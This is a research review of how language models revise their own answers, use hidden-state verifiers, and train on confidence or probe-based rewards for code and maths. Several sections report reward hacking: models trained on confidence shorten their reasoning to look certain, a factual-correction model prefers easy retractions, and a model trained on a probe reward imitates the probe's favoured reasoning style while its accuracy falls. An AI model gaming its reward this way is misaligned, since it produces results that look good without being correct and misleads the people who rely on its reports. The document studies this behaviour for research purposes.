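Revising can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so, as with steering, the net effect depends on how many of the first answers were correct.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 programs right, and revision fixes 30% of the wrong ones and breaks 20% of the right ones. Revising all 100 fixes 9 and breaks 14, so the total falls to 65. Now suppose the model revises only the programs with a low internal score, and these include 20 of the 30 wrong programs and 15 of the 70 right ones. Revision then fixes 6 and breaks 3, so the total rises to 73. This assumes that flagged programs are as easy to fix as the rest, which may be optimistic, since a low score can also mean that the task is too hard for the model.

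Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on reading comprehension, school maths and causal reasoning, but not on code. The models received no outside feedback. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. A gate based on features of the first answer, such as its confidence, gave mixed results. (It did not use hidden states.)

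| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal reasoning | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

In the second row, nearly all the gain comes from revising, and the gate adds almost nothing. Llama's starting score is far below its usual level on this benchmark, so many of the "corrections" may be repairs to unusually poor first attempts. In the last row, the gate eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that the test data was kept separate from the data used to build the gates.

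### LiLaVe, a gate that reads hidden states

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, built a gate from hidden states. They tested it only on maths, not code, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and less extensively with Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3.5-mini.

Piotrowski and colleagues' verifier, LiLaVe, uses 80 hidden states from each answer, taken from its last 16 tokens at five layers. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, estimates the chance that the answer is correct from each state. LiLaVe then averages the 80 estimates. The researchers trained a separate verifier for most benchmarks, using about 5,000 answers to 1,000 questions. The table compares LiLaVe's AUC with those of Llama's stated confidence, Llama's token probabilities, and the better of two 8-billion-parameter verifiers that read the answer's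 text.

| Benchmark | LiLaVe | Stated confidence | Token probability | Text-based verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic (reworded school maths) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic-p2 (with two added clauses) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

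These figures pool answers to different questions, so part of the signal may reflect question difficulty. That matters less here than in best-of-n selection, which compares answers to the same question. A revision gate is applied across different questions, and answers to harder questions are more likely to be wrong.

In conditional self-correction, the model answers once and revises only if LiLaVe's score is below a threshold. Revising every answer cut accuracy by 15–30 percentage points, but revising only low-scoring answers produced clear gains on linear equations and GSM-Symbolic-p2, and smaller ones on GSM-Symbolic and MATH500. The best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across benchmarks, and Piotrowski and colleagues seem to have picked it after seeing the results. Because a threshold of zero means never revising, the best threshold could not do worse than the original answers, so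 the smaller gains could be due to chance.

The wording of the prompt probably explains much of the damage from revising every answer. The prompt told Llama that its solution "contains mistakes and the answer is incorrect", even when the solution was correct. Zhang found a similar effect in reading comprehension, where prompts that pushed harder for a change did more harm than a neutral one.

LiLaVe's scores can also determine when to use more computation. In conditional majority voting, the model writes n more answers if the score is low, and a vote selects the final answer. If 300 of 1,000 questions score low and n is 16, the model writes 5,800 answers in total, compared with 16,000 for voting on every question. In tests on linear equations and GSM-Symbolic, this method was more accurate than ordinary voting with the same number of answers, over a wide range of totals. For code, the vote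 would need some other way to match answers, such as comparing the programs' outputs.

LiLaVe scored 1,319 answers in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop's processor, while a text-based verifier needed nearly 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU. The 3.4 seconds exclude the time needed to produce the hidden states. Piotrowski and colleagues put the speedup at no more than about twofold when the time to generate the answers is included. A verifier may also need retraining for new material. One trained on MATH had an AUC of only 0.53 on linear equations, although one trained on GSM8K reached 0.87.

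A verifier can use hidden states from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. When Llama read Phi's answers, a verifier on Llama's states did nearly as well as one on Phi's own (0.76–0.94 compared with 0.78–0.96). An open model could therefore be used to screen a closed model's answers. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) has a similar setup: a small frozen model reads the question and answer, and a classifier with 66,000 parameters scores the result. If the score is below 0.4, a separate component chooses where the answering model should start again.

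Hidden states may be a better trigger for revision than the model's uncertainty about its output. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) compared the two on counting objects in images. Corrections triggered by a probe on hidden states improved accuracy on all four datasets, by up to 16.2 percentage points, while corrections triggered by output entropy reduced it on two of them. Another approach is to train the model to retract claims that a probe flags, using the probe as a source of reward.

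### Repair with error messages

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models rarely corrected their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that weaker models could make code worse when trying to repair it. Unaided correction is still limited. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) tested several methods on 393 wrong maths answers from four models. Self-Reflection corrected 10.2% of them, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, corrected 17.3%. A guided check of the solution process corrected 38.7%.

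Repair from error messages now works much better. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models released in 2024 and 2025 up to four chances to repair each failed program. Each time, the model saw the task, its last attempt and the error message. The table shows the share of HumanEval tasks solved after each stage.

| Model | First attempt | One repair | Two repairs | Four repairs | Failures repaired |
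|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 60.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 89.6% | 57.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 63.6% |

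The gains were larger on MBPP, at 16 to 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement on both benchmarks came in the first two rounds. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the cause of an error before fixing it raised its HumanEval gain after two repairs from 6.7 to 12.2 points, though its scores also varied between sessions.

The error messages came from the same tests that graded the programs, so the results show what a model can do with a complete and trusted test suite. Extra attempts would help even without feedback. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote five independent programs per task, at least one was correct for 79.9% of tasks, a higher rate than it achieved with repair. For the other three models that Arimbur compared this way, repair did as well as independent attempts or better (by up to 3.6 points) and used 39–54% fewer tokens.

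Some repairs also had little to do with the program's logic, and this problem contributed to the withdrawn finding about a "repair direction" in Qwen3-4B. On 50 harder contest problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0% to 16%, but Arimbur attributes the initial 0% partly to the required input and output format.

Coding agents now routinely run tests. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,074 runs by an agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B and found that the agent had already run a test in 87.5% of the runs still active after 20,000 tokens.

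### Training a model to write its own tests

When a project has no tests, the model can write them. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this, using about 11,000 contest problems. The model writes a program and some test cases, and a Python interpreter runs the program on those cases. The results go into the prompt for the next attempt.

Each kind of turn has its own reward. The reward for a revised program is the improvement in its pass rate on the real tests. The reward for a set of test cases is the share that a known correct solution passes, plus the reward for the program that follows, which favours tests that lead to a useful revision. The reward for programs excludes the quality of the tests, because the model could otherwise write trivial programs that are easy to test. The share of valid test cases rose from about 50% to nearly 90%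 during training.

On LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved 36.9% of problems at the first turn, 39.5% by the third and 42.4% by the nineteenth, although it had trained with at most three turns. Revision corrected 10.56% of the wrong programs and broke 0.18% of the right ones. (Those rates imply a gain of about 6.6 points, but the measured gain from the first turn to the last was 5.5.) The model scored 29.6% before this training, so more than half of the improvement came from better first attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning with no revision reached 36.5%.

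During training, Jin and colleagues used the known solution to discard invalid test cases. When the model is in use, there is no known solution to check the tests against, so invalid tests can remain and a correct program can fail them.

### What a failing test adds to a low score

The program that should add up the odd numbers at even positions wrongly starts its loop at position 1. A low internal score might indicate only that the program has a 20% chance of being correct. A failing test gives the input [3, 4, 5, 7], the expected result 8 and the actual result 7, from which the model can work out that the loop visits the wrong positions.

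A probe's score also raises false alarms, so it would send some correct programs back to the model with a message that they are probably wrong, and the model could break them while revising. Arimbur's experiment avoided this risk because the model never revised a program that had passed its tests.

More specific feedback seems to make repair easier. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of errors when the message named an undefined variable or function, but only about 45% when the program ran and returned the wrong result. Arimbur notes that the message for wrong results gives little indication of the cause. These errors may also be harder to fix whatever the message contains.

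In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested how a bare warning affects agents that answer questions or carry out simulated household tasks. They did not test coding agents. A small critic model read the agent's steps and predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software added a warning to the agent's context. On a question-answering benchmark, the warnings lowered the success rates of three models by about 3, 6 and 29 percentage points. On household tasks, where Qwen3-8B almost always failed, they raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

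By the same arithmetic as for steering, warnings help overall only when the failure rate exceeds $d/(r + d)$, where $r$ is the share of failures that they turn into successes and $d$ is the share of successes that they turn into failures. In a pilot on the household tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, which put the threshold at about 82%. The agent's failure rate was above that, at about 89%. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would add only 4 to 8 points, because the agents are bad at using a correction partway through a task.

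For code, using a low score to trigger more testing may therefore work better than passing it to the model as criticism. A false alarm would then use some extra computation but leave the program unchanged, and if the fault is real, the tests could give the model a failing example to work from. None of these studies tried this combination.

### Stopping and restarting agents

For a coding agent, noticing a failure early could save dozens of steps. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest system that uses an agent's own hidden states, tested on a crafting game and a simulated shop with models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Linear probes score the agent after each of the first six rounds, and the system stops the run if failure seems likely. With thresholds meant to keep 90% of the runs that would succeed, agents generated 25–60% fewer tokens. In most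 settings the probes were informative from the first round, when signals from the agent's behaviour were barely better than chance.

These signals are less useful for coding agents. Probes can partly predict the state of an agent's code at each step, but early in a run they barely distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task. Monitors that read the agent's text have the same problem. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found that on SWE-bench Verified, such monitors reached an AUC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how hard other models found the task reached 0.92. Given the task's difficulty and the model's ability, the record of the run added practically no predictive power.

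A signal of difficulty can still save computation. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, dividing a fixed token budget among tasks by difficulty worked better than stopping runs that looked bad. But if the task itself is hard, restarting will not help much. Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts by replaying records from 147,002 runs, with monitors that read text. In 216 of 224 settings, letting the original run continue solved more tasks at lower cost than restarting. A restart throws away what the agent has learned about the project and leaves less of the budget for the new attempt.

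Keeping the agent's edits changes the result. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor that reads text to decide when to stop a run. The agent then starts again with a clean prompt but can inspect and apply the old edits. The table shows 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, with counts calculated from the published rates. The monitor stopped 194 of them, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

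| Restart | Failing runs rescued | Successful runs lost | Tasks solved | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.6% | – |
| From scratch | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| With the old edits available | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

The monitor was wrong about two-fifths of the runs it stopped, but restarting with saved edits still helped because it rarely turned a success into a failure. Wang and colleagues also tried redirecting the agent during a run with written advice from a stronger model. The share of tasks solved rose by 4.2 percentage points for a 9-billion-parameter agent and fell by 3.2 for Qwen3.6-27B, though either change could be due to chance.

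A hidden-state probe could replace the text monitor for open models. To justify the switch, it would have to beat both the monitor and randomly triggered restarts with the same edits available.

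## Can the model's own confidence replace tests as a training reward?

Unlike selection, steering and gated revision, training on a signal changes the model's parameters. The simplest reward that needs no tests is the model's confidence in its own output. In the main study on code, this reward produced small early gains at best. The answers then usually became shorter and accuracy fell, though one of the three models tested was an exception. Two other methods have done better without trusted tests, but both run the programs.

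Confidence is appealing as a reward mostly for practical reasons. Real projects often lack good tests, and measuring confidence takes almost no extra compute because the model already computes a probability for every token. Confidence is also somewhat related to correctness. In Miglani and colleagues' comparison, it ranked attempts at the same task about as well as a probe did.

### Four ways to score confidence

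Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compared four such rewards. Each one scores the model's probabilities at every token and averages the scores over the answer. Self-certainty, which *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) proposed as a reward, measures how far the probabilities $p$ are from treating all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary equally:

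$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform} \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} \log\big(V\,p(v)\big)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the model has just written `range(`. It gives "1" a probability of 0.7 and the other three tokens 0.1 each. The term for "1" is log 2.8 = 1.03, and the term for each other token is log 0.4 = −0.92. Self-certainty is the negative of the average of the four terms, which is 0.43. The table compares this model with a more confident one, assuming both write "1".

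| Reward for this token | Probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0.43 | 2.08 |
| Token entropy, with the sign reversed | −0.94 | −0.17 |
| Trajectory likelihood (log probability of the token written) | −0.36 | −0.03 |
| Probability gap between the top two tokens | 0.60 | 0.96 |

All four rewards rise with the model's confidence, whether or not it is right. For example, in the task of adding up the odd numbers at even positions, the loop should start at "0", but a model that chose "1" with equal confidence would get the same scores.

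These rewards use the model's output probabilities, not its hidden states, and they need no labelled programs. Training a probe does require labels, so a probe-based reward should have to outperform these rewards to justify the labelling.

### Early gains, then collapse

Jin and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 programming-contest problems. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The baseline used the same procedure with rewards from tests.

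With tests as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 15.4% at step 100, after about one pass through the problems. The table shows the results for the confidence rewards.

| Reward | Highest accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (about step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Trajectory likelihood | 15.1% (about step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
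| Probability gap | 15.0% (about step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |

Token entropy's peak score is 1.2 percentage points above the result with tests, a difference of about three of the 279 problems. That peak was picked with hindsight, and someone without tests would not know to stop training at step 30.

By step 100, the average answer had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on which confidence reward was used. With tests as the reward, it was still about 5,300. The number of words associated with reasoning fell from 12.5 per answer to about 4–5, and the answers became more repetitive, while the confidence scores kept rising. This is reward hacking, since the model raised its reward by writing answers that were easier to be sure of.

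### Why short, certain answers win

All four rewards can encourage a model to skip its reasoning, even though each is an average per token and doesn't directly favor short answers. Working out a solution involves many uncertain choices, while routine code is easy to predict. Suppose an answer has 80 tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 1.0 and 20 tokens of code with an average entropy of 0.1, for a reward of −0.82. If the model skips the reasoning and writes the code just as confidently, the reward rises to −0.10, whether or not the code still works.

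Adding predictable text also raises an average. With 400 tokens of perfectly predictable repetition at the end, the same answer would score −0.16. An appendix to the study reports something similar for every reward except self-certainty, with answers growing to about 8,000 tokens, near the 8,192 limit, when the model gave 16 answers per problem. The main text contradicts this, saying that all the answers shrank in the same setting. Either way, the model became almost completely certain without solving more problems.

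He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the wider problem using maths. They show that rewards of this kind sharpen the preferences a model already has. Their main example rewards the answer that most of the model's attempts agree on. If that answer starts with probability $p$, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives it probability

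$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta$ = 1, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.80 after one round and 0.92 after a second, though real training moves only part of the way at each step. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. When He and colleagues used trajectory likelihood to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, only three answers changed between right and wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it initially preferred.

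GRPO makes this worse on hard problems. With a test reward, if all 16 programs fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A confidence reward still ranks the 16 failures, so training makes the model more likely to write the ones it was most confident in.

Training on self-certainty also makes it less useful for telling correct programs from incorrect ones. After 105 steps, the model was more confident in both, and the gap in confidence between them was smaller than in the model trained with tests. The confidence reward is computed from the same probabilities that training changes, while a test suite stays fixed.

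### Can it at least provide a head start?

If confidence helps for the first 50 steps, developers could begin with it and bring in tests later. Jin and colleagues tried this on models from several points in the confidence training, giving each 40 more steps with tests.

After 50 steps of self-certainty training, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from tests alone. After 80 steps it reached only 12.5%, and after 105 steps 12.0%. A likely reason is that a collapsed model writes nearly the same program 16 times, so the programs tend to pass or fail together and GRPO has nothing to compare. The model recovered better from token-entropy training, reaching 14.8% when it started from step 105.

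The head start therefore did not improve accuracy. It might still save some test runs, since the model needed only 40 steps with tests. Confirming this would require knowing the model's accuracy after 40 steps with tests and no head start, which may already be close to 15%.

Other adjustments delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Outputs shrank more slowly with a small KL penalty, or with training on the LiveCodeBench problems themselves, but accuracy with self-certainty as the reward still fell from 16% to 10%. He et al. found the same pattern in maths, where their most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps before accuracy collapsed.

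### One model where confidence beat tests

Results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model give limited support for a general conclusion, and the model was trained on self-contained contest problems, not work on real projects. Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with longer answers and with two larger models. They also tried a random reward, which contains no information about the answers.

| Model | Tests | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
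|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, longer answers | 18.5% | 14.5% (probability gap) | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% (self-certainty) | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 22.1% | 17.1% (probability gap) | 15.5% |

For the first and last models, confidence did about as well as a random reward, so even the early gains may owe little to confidence. (The random result for Qwen2.5-Coder comes from a test with a longer answer limit.)

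Qwen3-4B is an exception. Self-certainty was 6.9 points ahead of tests, and the lead lasted until training stopped at step 105. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems the two were about level, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough capacity for confidence to work, but the larger 7-billion-parameter model did badly. The maths results suggest instead that Qwen3-4B's confidence was a better guide to correctness from the start. The collapse might also have come later, had training continued.

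*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports more favourable results for self-certainty on code. During training, models first wrote fewer invalid programs and then began to reason before writing code, while their LiveCodeBench accuracy rose. Different starting points may explain some of the difference, since a model that often writes invalid code has easy gains to make, while Jin and colleagues' small model had already trained on 800,000 reasoning examples. The description of how the outputs changed is based on only ten questions.

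### UCoder: running the programs and comparing them

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UCoder*, also trained models without outside data, but they ran the code. They started from the base versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The model invents programming problems, writes about 100 tests for each one and then writes 128 candidate programs. Software picks one program per problem in three stages:

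1. It keeps the programs that execute successfully on at least 80% of the tests.
2. It finds the largest group of programs that pass and fail the same tests.
3. Within that group, it takes the program with the highest execution rate and uses perplexity to separate close candidates.

The model then trains on the chosen programs by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the cycle repeats.

The selection rule's only internal signal is perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log probability, so it is trajectory likelihood in another form. The rule does not use hidden states, although the abstract's phrase "representation-based quality estimation" sounds like a probe.

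The smallest model gained the most. Over six rounds, its score rose from 72.0% to 85.2% on MBPP and from 13.0% to 22.9% on LiveCodeBench. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models' scores fell slightly on LiveCodeBench, from 22.1% to 20.6% and 21.4% respectively. These figures come from each model's best round, which makes the results look better. The smallest model's published scores for rounds 2 and 4 are identical on all ten measures, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

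Wu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the programs for the first round. The table gives the average over their ten measures, calculated from the published scores.

| How the training programs were chosen | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from successful programs | 41.6% | 49.0% | 51.6% |
| From the largest groups with matching outputs | 41.9% | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| Lowest perplexity | 44.0% | 50.2% | 52.6% |
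| Full method | 44.2% | 50.9% | 54.4% |

Choosing by perplexity alone achieved 2.3 of the full method's 2.6-point advantage over random choice for the smallest model, but only 1.0 of 2.8 points for the largest. Grouping by output alone added almost nothing. So confidence helped, and for the smallest model it seems to account for most of the benefit of careful selection. But the random choice was also made among programs that had run successfully, so this comparison leaves out much of what running the code contributed. It also covers only the first round, and the larger gains from later rounds cannot be divided this way.

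Confidence may be safer in this role because it is used only to choose among finished programs, after the software has discarded those that don't run. High confidence therefore cannot get an empty or broken program accepted.

### ERPO: penalizing the programs that disagree

UCoder relies on the idea that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this holds. Its method, ERPO, has the model write ten inputs for each problem, without expected outputs. ERPO then runs 16 candidate programs on these inputs and on the examples in the problem statement, and scores each program by the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output.

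For Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, the score predicted whether a program would pass the hidden tests with an AUC of 0.79. It was much better at identifying incorrect programs than correct ones. Of the programs that scored 0.5 or less, 92.0% were wrong, but so were 44.2% of those with a perfect score.

One problem asks for the sum $1 + N + N^2 + \dots + N^M$, or "inf" if the sum exceeds a billion. All 16 programs agreed on all ten generated inputs. Two of them still failed a hidden test with $N$ = 2 and $M$ = 29, printing the sum, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf". The generated inputs included $M$ = 20 and $M$ = 30, but none had a sum close enough to a billion to expose the error.

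ERPO therefore uses agreement only to discourage programs. Suppose four programs score 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.7 and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.10, 0.73, −0.37 and −1.46. ERPO sets the values for the top half to zero, so the model learns to avoid the last two programs without learning to copy the first two. A second term penalizes the model if its average token entropy rises above 0.5, because lowering the probability of bad programs can otherwise make the output more and more random.

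The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The last column is the average pass@1 on three other benchmarks that the model did not train on.

| Training | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, any of 16 attempts | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% | 13.8% |
| Agreement as an ordinary reward | 27.8% | 30.9% | 13.3% |
| The problems' public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% | 14.3% |
| ERPO | 36.7% | 46.3% | 25.4% |

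The model trained on the LiveCodeBench problems themselves, though without their tests or solutions, so the other benchmarks are stronger evidence. ERPO nearly doubled the score there. Three separate training runs gave almost the same results.

Agreement had the same weakness as confidence when used as an ordinary reward. It slightly raised single-attempt accuracy but reduced the share of problems the model could solve in 16 attempts, because the model also learned to repeat its most common mistakes. Much of the gain therefore depended on how ERPO used the result of running the code, not on running it alone.

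ERPO's ranking signal comes entirely from running programs, and only the entropy limit uses the model's own probabilities. The limit differs from a confidence reward because becoming more certain has no benefit once entropy is below the limit. Accuracy improved with all three limits that Xu and colleagues tried (0.2, 0.5 and 1.0), but they did not report results for ERPO without a limit, so how much the limit contributed is unknown. Confidence rewards might also do less harm if they only discouraged the least confident answers, but Jin and colleagues did not test that.

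## What happens when a probe supplies the reward?

Researchers train a probe on answers labelled right or wrong, so its score should track correctness more closely than the model's own confidence does. Probes used as training rewards have had one substantial success, in correcting factual text, and one clear failure, on number puzzles. No published study appears to use a correctness probe to reward a model for writing code. In the closest experiments, the reward comes from tests, and the probe is used only to reduce it when the model seems to be cheating.

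### Rewarding corrections to factual text

The strongest positive result comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long answers on subjects such as medicine and law. Google's larger model Gemini 2.5 Pro can check such claims with web searches, but running it throughout training would cost too much. Prasad and colleagues therefore had Gemini label a large set of examples in advance, and trained four probes to predict its verdicts. Each round of training then has four steps:

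1. Gemma writes a long answer.
2. One probe finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim, and a second estimates the chance that each claim is false.
3. If that chance is at least 0.7, a new prompt asks Gemma to keep, correct or retract the claim, and Gemma writes a short passage doing so.
4. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. These scores are the main part of the reward.

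The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model in training, so the reward depends only on that text. The model in training cannot raise the reward by changing its own activations while writing the same passage, though it could still learn to write passages that the probes overrate.

Other terms in the reward make that harder. A frozen copy of Gemma also acts as a judge. Unreadable passages score −0.2, and passages that are vague or don't match their stated purpose score 0. A good retraction scores about two-thirds as much as a good correction because retracting is easier. The reward also includes a KL penalty.

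The complete system left 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The table shows how the reduction builds up. Its figures are averages over three training runs, calculated from the published results.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original total removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, with no corrections in the text | 15.8 | 10% |
| Corrections placed in the text as Gemma writes | 9.6 | 35% |
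| Not counting the claims that those corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

So only 10 of the 58 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The largest part comes from how Gemma continues once its answer contains a correction, and much of that needs no training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web summary of the work, reports a 24.9% reduction from placing corrections in the untrained model's text.

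A fairer test of the training gives both models the same probes and one attempt at each correction. The untrained model then removes about 31% of the false claims and the trained model about 57%, so the probe reward accounts for roughly 26 percentage points. Letting the probes choose among 32 attempts adds about one more point.

### What it cost, and what else changed

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. That comparison leaves out the labels Gemini produced before training began, when it checked nearly five million claims twice each and graded more than 650,000 corrections and retractions. The dollar figures are also rough, since Goodfire puts the whole 360-step run at only about $2,500. For code, the saving would usually be smaller, because running a test suite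 is much cheaper than searching the web for every claim in a long answer.

Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the model had exploited the reward, and found few:

- The reward probes picked good corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and the original's, so training had not disabled them. They checked this on one training run.
- The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not simply said less.
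- Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by at most one point. The tenth, the general-knowledge test MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.
- In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

One weakness is that Gemini graded the final results with the same prompts it had used to label the probes' training data. If Gemini consistently accepted some kind of false claim, the probes would learn to accept it too, and the evaluation would count it as true. Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

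The detailed results show two ways in which the model did follow the reward rather than its purpose. At step 60, it was successfully retracting 50% of the false claims that the probes had caught, up from 13%, while successful corrections had fallen from about 4% to under 3%. It had found the easier way to earn a reward. The designers had planned for this with a penalty λ on retractions, which they adjust at every step:

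$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.2\,(\text{share of retractions} - 0.40)$$

If 90% of the passages are retractions, λ grows by 0.1 per step until correcting earns a higher reward than retracting. By the end of training, the model was correcting 17% of the caught claims and retracting 36%.

The other change, which lasted, was in how the model handled true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The original Gemma kept 29–43% of them, while the trained model kept almost none. Keeping a claim always earned zero reward, so the model had no incentive to defend a correct one. This did limited harm here because it affected only about one claim per answer, and the 58% figure already accounts for it. In code, the same habit would mean rewriting every working program that a probe wrongly flagged.

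### The same probe as selector, steering vector and reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) got the opposite result in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford University course project. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on puzzles that require an equation. For example, the model must make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, and 97 − 46 + 11 is a correct answer. An exact rule checks each equation.

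They first trained the model for 100 steps with this rule as the verifier, then fitted a logistic regression probe to the hidden state at the token that closes the model's reasoning, just before the answer. On 406 new puzzles, the probe separated right from wrong attempts with an AUC of 0.982. Among attempts at the same puzzle, the average AUC was 0.927, well above the same-task figures for code. When the model reaches that token, it has often worked out its equation and checked the arithmetic, which probably makes success easier to detect here than in a program.

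Using the probe to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, and a similar probe raised accuracy by 8.6 points on a model three times the size. When the model answered only if the probe's score was high, which was about half the time, 98% of its answers were right.

The probe had no measurable effect when used as a steering vector. Yeung and Ramaswamy added its direction to the model's hidden state in 97 unfinished attempts. Accuracy ranged from 7 points lower to 2 points higher than with a random vector, depending on the steering strength.

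They then used the probe's estimated chance of success as the only reward, and used the exact rule only to measure success. Run A started from the model they had fitted the probe on. Run B started from an earlier version, which they had not yet trained with the exact rule.

| Step | Run A, probe's score | Run A, true accuracy | Run B, probe's score | Run B, true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% | 0.47 | 30% |
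| 20 | 0.56 | 58% | 0.86 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% | 0.96 | 22% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% | 0.99 | 20% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% | 0.99 | 17% |

For the first 20 steps, run A looked like a success. After that the reward kept rising, so someone without the exact rule would have seen only improvement. The KL penalty was far too weak to help. With a weight of 0.001 and a final divergence of 0.37, it came to only about 0.0004, while the reward rose by 0.54.

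The collapse resembles the one under confidence rewards, although this signal was much more accurate to begin with.

### How a wrong answer earned a high score

In the probe's training data, right answers tended to come with a certain style of reasoning. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of marker of this style, including "step by step", numbered steps and statements that the result had passed a check. In the model trained with the exact rule, 15% of attempts had at least three of them, and the number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32. By the end of run B, every attempt had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model gave the wrong answer (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

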